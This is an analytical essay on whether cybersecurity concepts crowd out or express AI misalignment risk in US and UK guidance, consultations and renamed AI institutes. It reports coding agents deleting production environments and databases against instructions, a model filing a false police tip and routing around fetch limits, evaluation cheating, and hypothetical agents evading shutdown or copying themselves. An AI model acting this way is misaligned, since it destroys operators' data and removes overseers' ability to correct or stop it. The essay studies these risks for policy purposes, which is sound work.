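# How cybersecurity concepts shape which AI risks regulators attend to

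## Security terms, AI risk terms and how consultations feed into guidance

Cybersecurity is the practice of protecting computers, networks and the information on them from attack. Over decades of this work, governments have built up standards, trained staff and a shared vocabulary. Since about 2024, officials in the United States and elsewhere have used much of that vocabulary to write guidance on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's database. Most of the vocabulary was developed to deal with attackers, but some of the risks that worry AI researchers most involve no attacker, only a system that does something its makers and users did not want. The security vocabulary may draw officials' attention away from those risks, or it may give officials a practical way to write them down, and the effect could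 well differ from one concept to the next.

### An outage without an attacker

In December 2025 an Amazon Web Services cloud service went down for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Amazon employees who spoke anonymously to the *Financial Times* blamed Kiro, the company's AI coding agent. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026), which summarizes the newspaper's story, cites people familiar with the matter who say Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected. In a statement collected in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, Amazon denied that AI was the cause and attributed a brief interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls.

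According to the employees, nobody broke in, tricked the agent or asked for a deletion. This makes the event hard to place in an official category. A security officer would probably start with the US legal definition of an incident, which covers harm to a system "without lawful authority" and breaches of security policy. The officer would then have to decide how to treat an agent whose permissions were genuine.

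The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) hosts a monitor that classifies news stories by whether an AI system did harm. In April 2026 a different coding agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds. The monitor's entry, the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), classifies this as an "AI Incident" because customers lost reservations and records. An AI system generates these entries, and they do not represent the OECD's official views. Kiro's outage would also count by this test, as would many other failures, because the label depends on whether there was harm, not on whether the agent went against anyone's instructions.

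In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA defined a "control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has set to define the task or maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The agencies use "super intelligence" or "SI" for the same systems that older texts call "AI" because President Trump ordered the change in September 2026 (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

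PocketOS fits this category well because the agent reportedly ignored a standing instruction against destructive commands (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). Kiro is harder to classify, since it seems to have used access that a person granted by mistake. The agencies' definition includes "implicit" policies, so whether Kiro fits depends on whether deleting a live environment breaks an unwritten rule.

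### The security vocabulary

Security engineers usually start with the *threat actor*, a person or group that attacks or might attack a system, such as a criminal gang seeking a ransom. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, such as a server's unchanged factory password. The *attack surface* is all the places an attacker could target. If an AI agent reads email, every incoming message is part of its attack surface, because a stranger can write instructions in a message and hope that the agent follows them. Practitioners call this prompt injection.

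Security engineers defend three properties, known as the *CIA triad*: confidentiality, integrity and availability. In a bank's customer database, for example, a leak breaks confidentiality, a secret change to the balances breaks integrity, and a crash that locks everyone out breaks availability. An *incident* is, roughly, an event that damages or threatens one of these properties, or that violates the rules protecting them. A standard example is a ransomware attack that encrypts a hospital's records.

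Some of these terms imply an attacker more strongly than others. A threat actor is an attacker by definition, and a vulnerability or an attack surface makes little sense without one. The triad is more neutral. A flood can take a data centre offline just as a hacker can, and Kiro's outage was a loss of availability.

The triad is also limited because it covers only harm to systems and information. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which the company's model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. IANS reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) that, in one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. No data leaked and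 no system went down. Counting the false tip as harm to the integrity of police records would make any lie typed into a form a security matter. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these cases minimal, but they are still good examples of behaviour that the triad describes badly.

### The AI risk vocabulary

People who study AI risk sort harms mainly by cause. *Misuse* means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write scam messages. An *accident* is unintended harm, as when a self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual light.

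*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two examples in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an independent team, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In the first, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location rather than to collect the coin, and nothing in its training had distinguished the two goals. Misalignment can also arise because the stated goal is a poor stand-in for the real one. In the second example, researchers trained AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, and the systems became more persuasive to the raters but no more accurate.

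A model's *propensity* is what it tends to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. For example, a model may be able to write a working computer virus but almost never do so unless asked. Testers measure ability by pushing a model as hard as they can. To measure propensity, they give it ordinary work with opportunities to misbehave and count how often it does. This is slower, and there is more room for disagreement about what qualifies as ordinary work.

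*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An example would be a system that copies itself onto computers its developer cannot reach and keeps running after the developer tries to shut it down. They exclude the slower process in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop making decisions themselves, which they discuss under human autonomy. They also separate these scenarios from present-day cases of AI behaving in unintended ways. A "control incident", by contrast, can be small and reversible. Kiro's outage falls well short of loss of control in their sense because people restored the service the same day.

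According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require AI systems to have the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gave them the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems did not yet have those capabilities, a judgement that will become outdated sooner than the three conditions themselves. Experts disagree widely on other questions, with some regarding human extinction as a plausible outcome and others expecting monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

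Of the three factors, the environment overlaps most with existing security concepts. Bengio and colleagues break it down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what access the AI system has, and what permissions it holds. Security engineers already work on access and permissions. There is also a tradition of testing capabilities. Propensity has no ready counterpart in ordinary security work, so it is the factor most likely to be left out when officials write in security terms.

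### Where safety ends and security begins

Whether Kiro's deletion is a matter for AI safety or AI security depends on which definitions are used. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two mainly by what needs protecting. Safety work protects the outside world from the system, and security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. A car that hits a pedestrian is a safety failure, and poisoned training data is a security failure. The paper describes the same division in older industries. In nuclear negotiations, diplomats treated accidents and malicious acts separately, and the laws and information-sharing arrangements for each then developed differently.

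The two fields also set up their problems differently. A safety engineer typically treats the range of situations a system will meet as roughly fixed, and chooses the design with the lowest expected harm, averaged across them. A security engineer faces an opponent who studies the design and then picks the worst situation available. This makes the problem a min-max game, in which the engineer chooses the design that minimises the maximum harm an attacker can cause, and has to choose again once the attacker adapts.

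Qi and colleagues also showed what security thinking can add. A security engineer would count a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, as a failure whatever the model then produces, because the safeguard is itself worth defending. Critics had dismissed jailbreaks because the bomb-making advice they produced was too naive to be dangerous. Security thinking also allows an official to record that a misaligned agent slipped past a monitor before this has hurt anybody.

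The worry in 2024 was that AI rules would leave out security. Academics might campaign for "AI safety" rules, intending the phrase to include attacks, while policymakers who treated safety and security as separate subjects might write rules that didn't cover attacks. Conversely, an official may use "security" to include misaligned agents, while readers trained in security may look only for intruders.

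*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks, preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability (the CIA triad). In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a message. If the channel is noisy, she can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and a mismatch shows that noise has garbled something. But a checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new checksum for her version. To guard against Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold.

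By this standard Kiro's deletion is a safety matter, and so is misalignment in general, which Lin and colleagues group with software bugs and specification errors. But a capable agent may not behave like random noise. Anthropic also described Claude working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. The company did not attribute this to an attacker, but the model got round the obstacle much as Eve gets round the checksum. A checksum-style defence, built for errors that do not adapt, would work badly here. Engineers need tools that can withstand an adversary like Eve, even though the problem counts as safety under the intent-based scheme, and this is probably the best technical argument for borrowing from cybersecurity.

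Bengio and colleagues define safety the most broadly of the three groups. In their glossary, a system is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction, and security is the narrower property of resisting technical interference. Someone who uses a chatbot to commit fraud is therefore a safety problem under their definition, but a security problem for Lin and colleagues, who count intentional misusers as adversaries.

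### Three meanings of "AI security"

In policy writing, "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from attack, such as prompt injection against a customer-service agent. It can mean protecting AI laboratories from theft, especially of model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model. It can also mean national security, where the concern is what rival states might do with AI or to it.

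*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) combines all three in a single agenda, based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. These experts ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first for importance, permission frameworks for AI agents third, and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights eighth. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services.

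The agenda includes the study of "self-attacks", in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it. The experts ranked this work fifth for cost-effectiveness. It did not reach the top ten for importance, although the items ranked ninth and tenth, on formal verification and on risk management for agents, would partly overlap with it. Because a single security agenda can cover such varied topics, the word "security" in an office's title is little guide to which risks it addresses. The US and British governments' decision in 2025 to drop "safety" from the names of their AI institutes is therefore weak evidence about the institutes' priorities.

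### The agencies and the request for information

Four US bodies come up repeatedly:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and guidelines, most of them voluntary for private companies.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is NIST's unit for evaluating advanced AI models and working with their developers; in the October 2026 text, NIST's centre has a longer name and the abbreviation CAISSI.
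- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to defend civilian government networks and works with the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps to protect military and intelligence systems.

When an agency wants outside views before it writes guidance, it often issues a *request for information* (RFI). Staff publish a list of questions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, usually with a deadline a month or two away. Companies, trade associations, academics and private citizens then file comments, which the agency normally posts online. Staff read and sort the comments and sometimes publish a summary. The agency may then issue guidance, often first as a draft for another round of comment. It has no duty to respond to comments on an RFI, but in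 a formal rulemaking it must respond to the significant ones, and a court can strike down the rule if it fails to.

Whoever words the consultation questions has a good deal of influence over the guidance. Suppose an agency asks which threats and vulnerabilities affect AI agents. A commenter worried about how models tend to behave can describe misalignment as a kind of threat, which staff can easily file under the question. Or the commenter can explain that the question leaves something out, and risk that staff sorting hundreds of comments will have no heading for the reply. The questions, comments and eventual guidance are generally public, so an outsider can check whether a concern made it from one stage to the next. But outsiders can't see the staff's discussions, or the views of people who read the questions and decided the consultation was not for them.

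Officials have practical reasons to word AI guidance in security terms. Qi and colleagues pointed out that NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework treats safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST referred readers to fields such as transport and healthcare for safety practices, but for security it could refer them to its own Cybersecurity Framework, which people at agencies and large companies already know. Defence contractors that handle sensitive information must meet NIST security requirements, so officials can add new AI practices in the same format to contracts with little redrafting. Federal agencies already report security incidents to CISA, but there is no similarly long-established channel for reporting model misbehaviour. Working relationships also matter. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, quoted experts who feared that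 a White House group without CISA could have trouble dealing with infrastructure operators.

NIST, NSA and CISA openly based their October 2026 practices on the Cybersecurity Framework and NIST's guide to incident response, and attached a framework code to many of the recommendations. The advice to limit an agent's access to what its task requires has a code because security engineers have long applied the same principle, *least privilege*, to human users and ordinary programs. There is no code for the advice to give an agent clear instructions about its task and its limits.

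## How to tell crowding out from expression

The agencies gave advice about clear instructions even though no framework code covered it, so guidance can address a topic that the vocabulary has no term for. Judging whether a missing term led officials to leave something out in a particular case requires some idea of what they would have written without the borrowed concept.

### The two arguments

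A borrowed concept *crowds out* a risk if it causes the risk to receive less attention than it otherwise would. The argument that this has happened to misalignment has three premises:

1. Officials have limited attention. A team with two months to write forty pages has to leave things out.
2. The concept excludes the risk. An official who is collecting examples of "threat actors" will probably pass over an agent that deleted a database on its own initiative.
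3. The regulator would otherwise have covered the risk.

The argument that a cybersecurity concept crowded out misalignment fails if the regulator had enough staff to add a chapter on misalignment, if officials read the concept more loosely than its definition suggests, or if the regulator was never going to write about misalignment.

*Expression* is the opposite effect, in which a concept gets a risk into official texts that would otherwise omit it. A claim of expression holds only if the concept can stretch to cover the risk and the regulator would otherwise have stayed silent. A concept stretches if people can apply it to a case without an attacker and still know what to do next. "Incident" stretches fairly well, since a response team can isolate a misbehaving agent much as it isolates an infected laptop. It is harder to stretch "threat actor", because the natural next step is to identify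 the attacker, and in these cases there isn't one.

Both arguments depend on guesses about what the regulator would have written without the concept, but the guesses are opposite. Earlier drafts and other documents by the same agency or similar agencies abroad can help test them. If a draft covers misaligned agents but the final version covers hackers in the same place, that is some evidence of crowding out. If misaligned agents first appear under a heading that the agency has used for years, that is some evidence of expression. However, a change of government or a well-publicised accident could produce either pattern. A single concept could also have both effects. For instance, it could lead a regulator to include agents that sabotage their operators but leave out agents that flatter them.

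The case for expression is older than most of the guidance on agents. In 2024 Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, recommended adapting cybersecurity frameworks to the risks of advanced AI. A framework can list the functions an organisation has to perform, as NIST's does, assign safety and security work to each stage of a model's development, or catalogue attackers' techniques. Ee and colleagues advised developers and policymakers to start with the functions. This was probably the best choice for anyone worried about misalignment, because "detect" and "respond", unlike a catalogue of attackers' techniques, make sense without an attacker.

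### Four levels of attention

Suppose a regulator publishes the sentence, "Operators should monitor AI agents for signs of compromise." This leaves out misalignment, because "compromise" implies that someone has tampered with the agent. The regulator could extend the sentence to cover misalignment in four steps.

| Level of attention | What the regulator changes |
|---|---|
| Named | The sentence now ends "for signs of compromise or misalignment." |
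| Defined without an attacker | A new sentence follows: "An agent is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, even if nobody has tampered with it." |
| Given a test or control | The regulator adds: "Before deployment, operators should give the agent routine tasks that it could finish faster by breaking a rule, and record how often it does so." |
| Attached to a duty | The regulator adds: "Operators must send us the results, and must report any serious case after deployment within 72 hours." |

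Naming a risk takes the regulator one word and may achieve little. A security team that doesn't know the term "misalignment" could mistake it for another symptom of hacking. The definition prevents this mistake but doesn't give the team anything to do. The test gives them a task, and it measures the agent's propensity to break the rule, since the agent is free to follow it. The duty to run the test gives a busy operator a reason to do so.

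Real texts often skip steps. A law may require companies to report "serious incidents" without mentioning misalignment, and whether the duty covers misalignment then depends on whether an incident must involve an attacker. Some controls also protect people from risks that the people who wrote them never considered. A rule of least privilege written only to stop intruders would still have limited the damage from Kiro, the Amazon coding agent whose permissions were broader than expected. The levels measure attention to a risk, which can differ considerably from protection against it. They also don't establish what caused that attention, because a regulator might have reached the same level using a different vocabulary.

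### Whether attention is zero-sum

The best experimental evidence comes from an older dispute about whether warnings of human extinction distract people from present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States in February 2024, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom in May, and the third had 4,800 in the United States in June.

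Each participant in a treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and another about AI's benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing style. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be. The third experiment included all three ratings.

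The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate risks also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, whereas they should have fallen if attention were zero-sum. The increase in the third experiment could easily be chance after adjusting for the number of hypotheses, since the researchers had registered 69 in advance. Participants also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they saw.

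One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). In the third experiment, which had a larger sample, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems fair, although a small effect on perceived impact remains possible.

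The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the result to support a more general presumption that concern about one AI risk usually adds to concern about others. In economics, two goods are substitutes if buying one makes people want less of the other, and complements if it makes them want more. The post allows that one worry sometimes displaces another, but treats this as the exception. A government agency might see a complementary effect if it has already paid for an office that takes reports of hacking around the clock, because it costs relatively little to have the same staff take reports of AI agents that misbehave by themselves.

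But the experimental results may not apply to agencies. A survey participant can raise the ratings of two risks at once, but an analyst who spends a month on prompt injection can't spend that month on misalignment. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for some rankings, which force a choice, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings. Five headlines are also a much weaker influence than years of training and standard forms. And the treatment changed which risk people read about, whereas the question about cybersecurity concerns the terms officials use to describe a risk. A closer experiment would give incident handlers the same account of a misbehaving agent but different reporting forms, and compare what they recorded.

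*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes a similar distinction, treating the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. So the premise that officials have limited attention is plausible, and likely true of small teams with deadlines, but no experiment has established how much attention to one risk reduces attention to another inside an agency.

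### What concepts do in a new field

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Critics of the analogy point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz found that many uses of the analogy don't depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike.

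Some researchers adapt an existing concept, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states refrain from trying to dominate the world with AI because rivals could attack the infrastructure this would require. Others draw lessons from failures such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and Boudreaux and colleagues infer that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. The plan's history also makes it easier to discuss ambitious proposals today, since governments once took one seriously.

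This gives some support to expression, since it suggests that a concept from a poorly matched field can still be useful. But scholars who compare AI with nuclear weapons know they are making a comparison and can stop where it no longer fits, while an official who fills in the "vulnerability" box on a standard form may not notice any comparison. Hatz also included only works that used the nuclear domain to make recommendations about AI, so we can't learn from the review which subjects the analogy led other researchers to neglect.

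According to *securitisation* theory in political science (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998), an issue becomes a security matter when people succeed in presenting it as an existential threat that calls for extraordinary measures. The theory explains less about what officials do afterwards. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that officials then fit the threat into their institutions' existing habits, so governments that all talk about "AI safety" end up regulating different things.

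They tested this on US, EU and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words along each text and counted which terms fell inside it together. For each pair of terms, *x* and *y*, they then computed normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log[ p(*x*, *y*) / (p(*x*) p(*y*)) ] / −log p(*x*, *y*)

Here p(*x*) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and p(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. The score is 0 if the terms appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 if they only ever appear together.

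In the EU texts, the term closest to "safety" was "health" (0.517), followed by "security" (0.319). Guo and Zhang take this as a sign that the EU treats AI like a medical device or a machine, a product to certify before sale. In the US texts, the closest terms were "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342), with "security" much lower (0.154). The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the term closest to it was "stability" (0.242).

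If these results are right, American officials already used "safety" mainly to mean that a system works dependably. Neither misalignment nor loss of control appears among the twenty closest terms in any of the three lists. That weakens the case for crowding out, which occurs only if regulators would otherwise have covered those risks.

The American result is weakly supported, though. "Robustness" appears in only 15 of the US windows, 14 of which also contain "safety". A 15-word window that moves one word at a time catches each occurrence of a word 15 times, so the strongest association in the US texts probably comes from a single use of "robustness". The same is true of "reliability". The European link between safety and health is much better supported, with 715 shared windows. Guo and Zhang also caution that policy texts record an ideal of governance, and that officials may enforce something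 else.

### National security and the renamed institutes

Governments may have lost interest in some AI risks for reasons that had little to do with cybersecurity concepts, such as wanting to compete with China, help their own companies grow, or avoid anything that looked like censorship. In that case, the same political decision would also have led to the spread of security vocabulary, and rewriting the guidance in different terms would not restore attention to the neglected risks. The British and American AI institutes are good cases for examining this because both changed their names and published what they planned to work on.

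When the British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it listed four subjects for evaluation: capabilities with peaceful and harmful uses, effects on society, the safety and security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. They stressed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same month, Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration on "inclusive" and "ethical" AI at a summit in Paris. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, worried in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue.

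The British institute's work on misalignment nonetheless grew. In July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The new name thus coincided with less emphasis on bias and more money for alignment. Neither change looks like the effect of a cybersecurity concept, and the second is the opposite of what we would expect if the word "security" displaced concern about misaligned systems.

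The American institute started from a narrower position. In July 2024, while "safety" was still in its name, it issued draft guidance on managing the *misuse* of powerful models. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on 29 May that the new name would keep the word. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would instead become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Either the report was wrong or officials changed their minds very late, and neither possibility suggests that they had long planned to drop the word "safety".

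Lutnick gave his reasons in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. The centre was to measure and improve the security of AI systems, arrange voluntary agreements with developers, and lead evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. Those evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre would also compare American systems with adversaries' systems, coordinate with other agencies, and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation.

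This list omits misalignment and loss of control. The closest item is a duty to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. That duty would not cover an uncompromised American model that hid its behaviour from its users, although the more general promise to identify threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad" might. However, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as the same core mission under a new name.

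The next renaming had even less to do with risk. It followed from an order on terminology, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which President Trump signed on 29 September. By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Giella reported Trump's later explanation that the technology is "not artificial, it's super". According to Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Trump wanted to rebrand the technology while others were calling for limits on its development.

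NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and small edits about which NIST staff will help. A legal definition could still make a difference. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft one. Developers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human abilities, and a definition that followed this usage would leave out the coding agents that delete databases today.

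The centre's duties stayed the same, but its work broadened. Much of it still concerns capabilities and foreign competition. The centre has assessed models from the Chinese company Z.ai, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", which usually means how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. But the centre has also published a research post, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. Such cheating is a form of *specification gaming*, in which a system meets the letter of an objective in a way that defeats its purpose, and it can happen without an attacker. The centre also helped to write the October 2026 practices on control incidents. The mandate for "demonstrable risks" apparently could include misbehaving agents once their misbehaviour was easy to demonstrate.

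There are other signs of a broad turn to national security. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from June, has "security" in its title. Draft bill text from the House Science Committee (2026), from the same month, would have NIST establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation". These titles are weak evidence of cybersecurity's influence in particular, but decisions about who runs an office can bring in cybersecurity concepts. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarising a story in The Information, reports that around April Lutnick invited the White House science director and the National Cyber Director to help manage the centre. A political decision may put cybersecurity specialists in charge, and they may then choose the terms they know. In that case, the national-security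 explanation and crowding out would both be partly right.

The two explanations make somewhat different predictions. If national security is the full explanation, bias should lose attention even in documents with little cybersecurity vocabulary, and biological weapons should keep it. Both the British and the American remits fit this prediction well. If cybersecurity concepts have an effect of their own, misalignment should get less attention in documents built around those concepts than in others that the same government wrote at about the same time. The remits are too short and too general to test this second prediction.

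### Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, give reasons to doubt that more official attention to misalignment would be a good thing, as the discussion so far has assumed. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, and they worry about borrowing from safety engineering. In their view, AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken over terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and given them weaker meanings, which they call "safety revisionism".

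A safety engineer in the older sense needs to know how much risk society will accept. Khlaaf and Myers West trace this idea to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths per million people per year, comparable to the risks of ordinary life. He also noticed that people may consider it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, though the total time is the same. Since choices like these involve values, Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should estimate the risks and let others decide which are acceptable.

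Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI technologists now do both jobs. They say technologists have used appeals to an arms race with China and to speculative existential risks to justify adopting AI in defence and critical infrastructure under lower standards than other systems must meet. A text could therefore discuss misalignment at length and still protect nobody. The invented guidance above has this weakness because it tells operators to record how often an agent breaks a rule but sets no limit on how often that may happen.

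One possible reply is that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments count against the simple claim that talk of existential risk makes people forget present harms, although they don't address who sets the thresholds. Another is that Starr's method is harder to apply to a misaligned agent than to a reactor valve, because an agent may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, so its failure rate in the laboratory may be misleading. A third is that existential risk is not needed to explain the American changes of 2025. Lutnick spoke of innovation and censorship, and his department's list of duties does not mention extinction.

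These replies weaken the claim about who lowered the standards more than they weaken the demand for thresholds. If a laboratory failure rate is unreliable, that is a reason to demand a larger safety margin, and someone still has to decide how large. Khlaaf and Myers West are probably right that regulators have mostly avoided this decision, whichever vocabulary they use.

### Why counting documents is difficult

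Researchers could test for crowding out by coding hundreds of policy documents by subject and checking whether coverage of misalignment declines as coverage of cybersecurity grows, but coding schemes often put the two together. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a tool that scores AI policies on five attributes, one of which is "Safety & Security". "National Security" is separate. They developed the scheme using 91 policies and interviews with 24 experts, then checked it on 883 American documents from AGORA, a database at Georgetown University.

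Under such a scheme, a bill that requires companies to protect model weights from thieves and a bill that requires them to test for misaligned behaviour could both score highly on the same attribute. If legislators replaced testing requirements with weight protection over several years, the average score might not change, and a researcher would conclude that nothing had happened. Some of the experts whom Carvão and colleagues interviewed wanted as little overlap as possible between attributes, while others thought it useful to see that one policy served several goals. The combined category is reasonable for the tool's purpose of comparing the broad priorities of bills, but it hides whether a bill addresses theft or misaligned behaviour.

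Keyword searches also produce errors. A search for "misalignment" would miss the American definition of a control incident, and a search for "security" would return export controls alongside password rules. In Chinese texts, a search for *anquan* would not separate safety from security. Tracking the phrase "artificial intelligence" in American documents would wrongly suggest that the government lost interest in the subject in October 2026. Reading passages one at a time and assigning each a level of attention avoids most of these errors, but it limits a researcher to far fewer texts, and two careful readers will sometimes disagree about whether a definition requires an attacker.

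## What two US consultations asked and who answered

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan, and received 10,068 submissions. In January 2026 CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, asked a much narrower question about the security of AI agents. If security vocabulary makes commenters less likely to raise misalignment, we would expect them to have raised it more often in response to the general question. This is only a rough test, because the consultations also took place in different years and attracted different people.

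The 2025 question was open but not neutral. The consultation's official page, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, says the plan's purpose is to define the actions needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance", and also mentions unnecessary burdens. Respondents could warn about loss of control, but they had to either present the warning as good for American dominance or dispute the premise.

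### What CAISI asked about AI agents

CAISI published its questions on 8 January 2026, in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), and took replies until 9 March. The opening summary warns of "hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits", all of which need an attacker. The background section is broader. It sets aside the flaws that agents share with ordinary software and lists three new risks that come from the machine learning models inside them:

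1. Attackers feed a model hostile data, either during training or while it is working.
2. Someone deliberately plants a backdoor in a model.
3. An uncompromised model threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity anyway, for instance because it games its specification or pursues "misaligned objectives".

Officials named misalignment in a request about security, and by writing "uncompromised" they made clear that no attacker is necessary. On the four-level scale of attention, misalignment is a risk that officials have named and come close to defining without reference to an attacker. They didn't explain what makes an objective misaligned, so a security engineer unfamiliar with the term would have had to look it up.

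CAISI also told commenters that it did not want general feedback on people misusing agents to carry out cyberattacks, probably because NIST already had draft guidance on misuse. Still, the request invited comments on misaligned models but not on hackers who use AI, which would be surprising if security officials thought only about human attackers.

The main restriction is that an uncompromised model counts only if it threatens one of the three properties in the CIA triad. Some examples show where this draws the line:

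| What an uncompromised model does | Property at risk | Does it fit NIST's wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a customer database to finish a task faster | Availability | Yes |
| Edits a test so that broken code passes | Integrity | Yes |
| Rewrites the script that its operator uses to shut it down | Integrity | Yes, although NIST does not mention shutdown |
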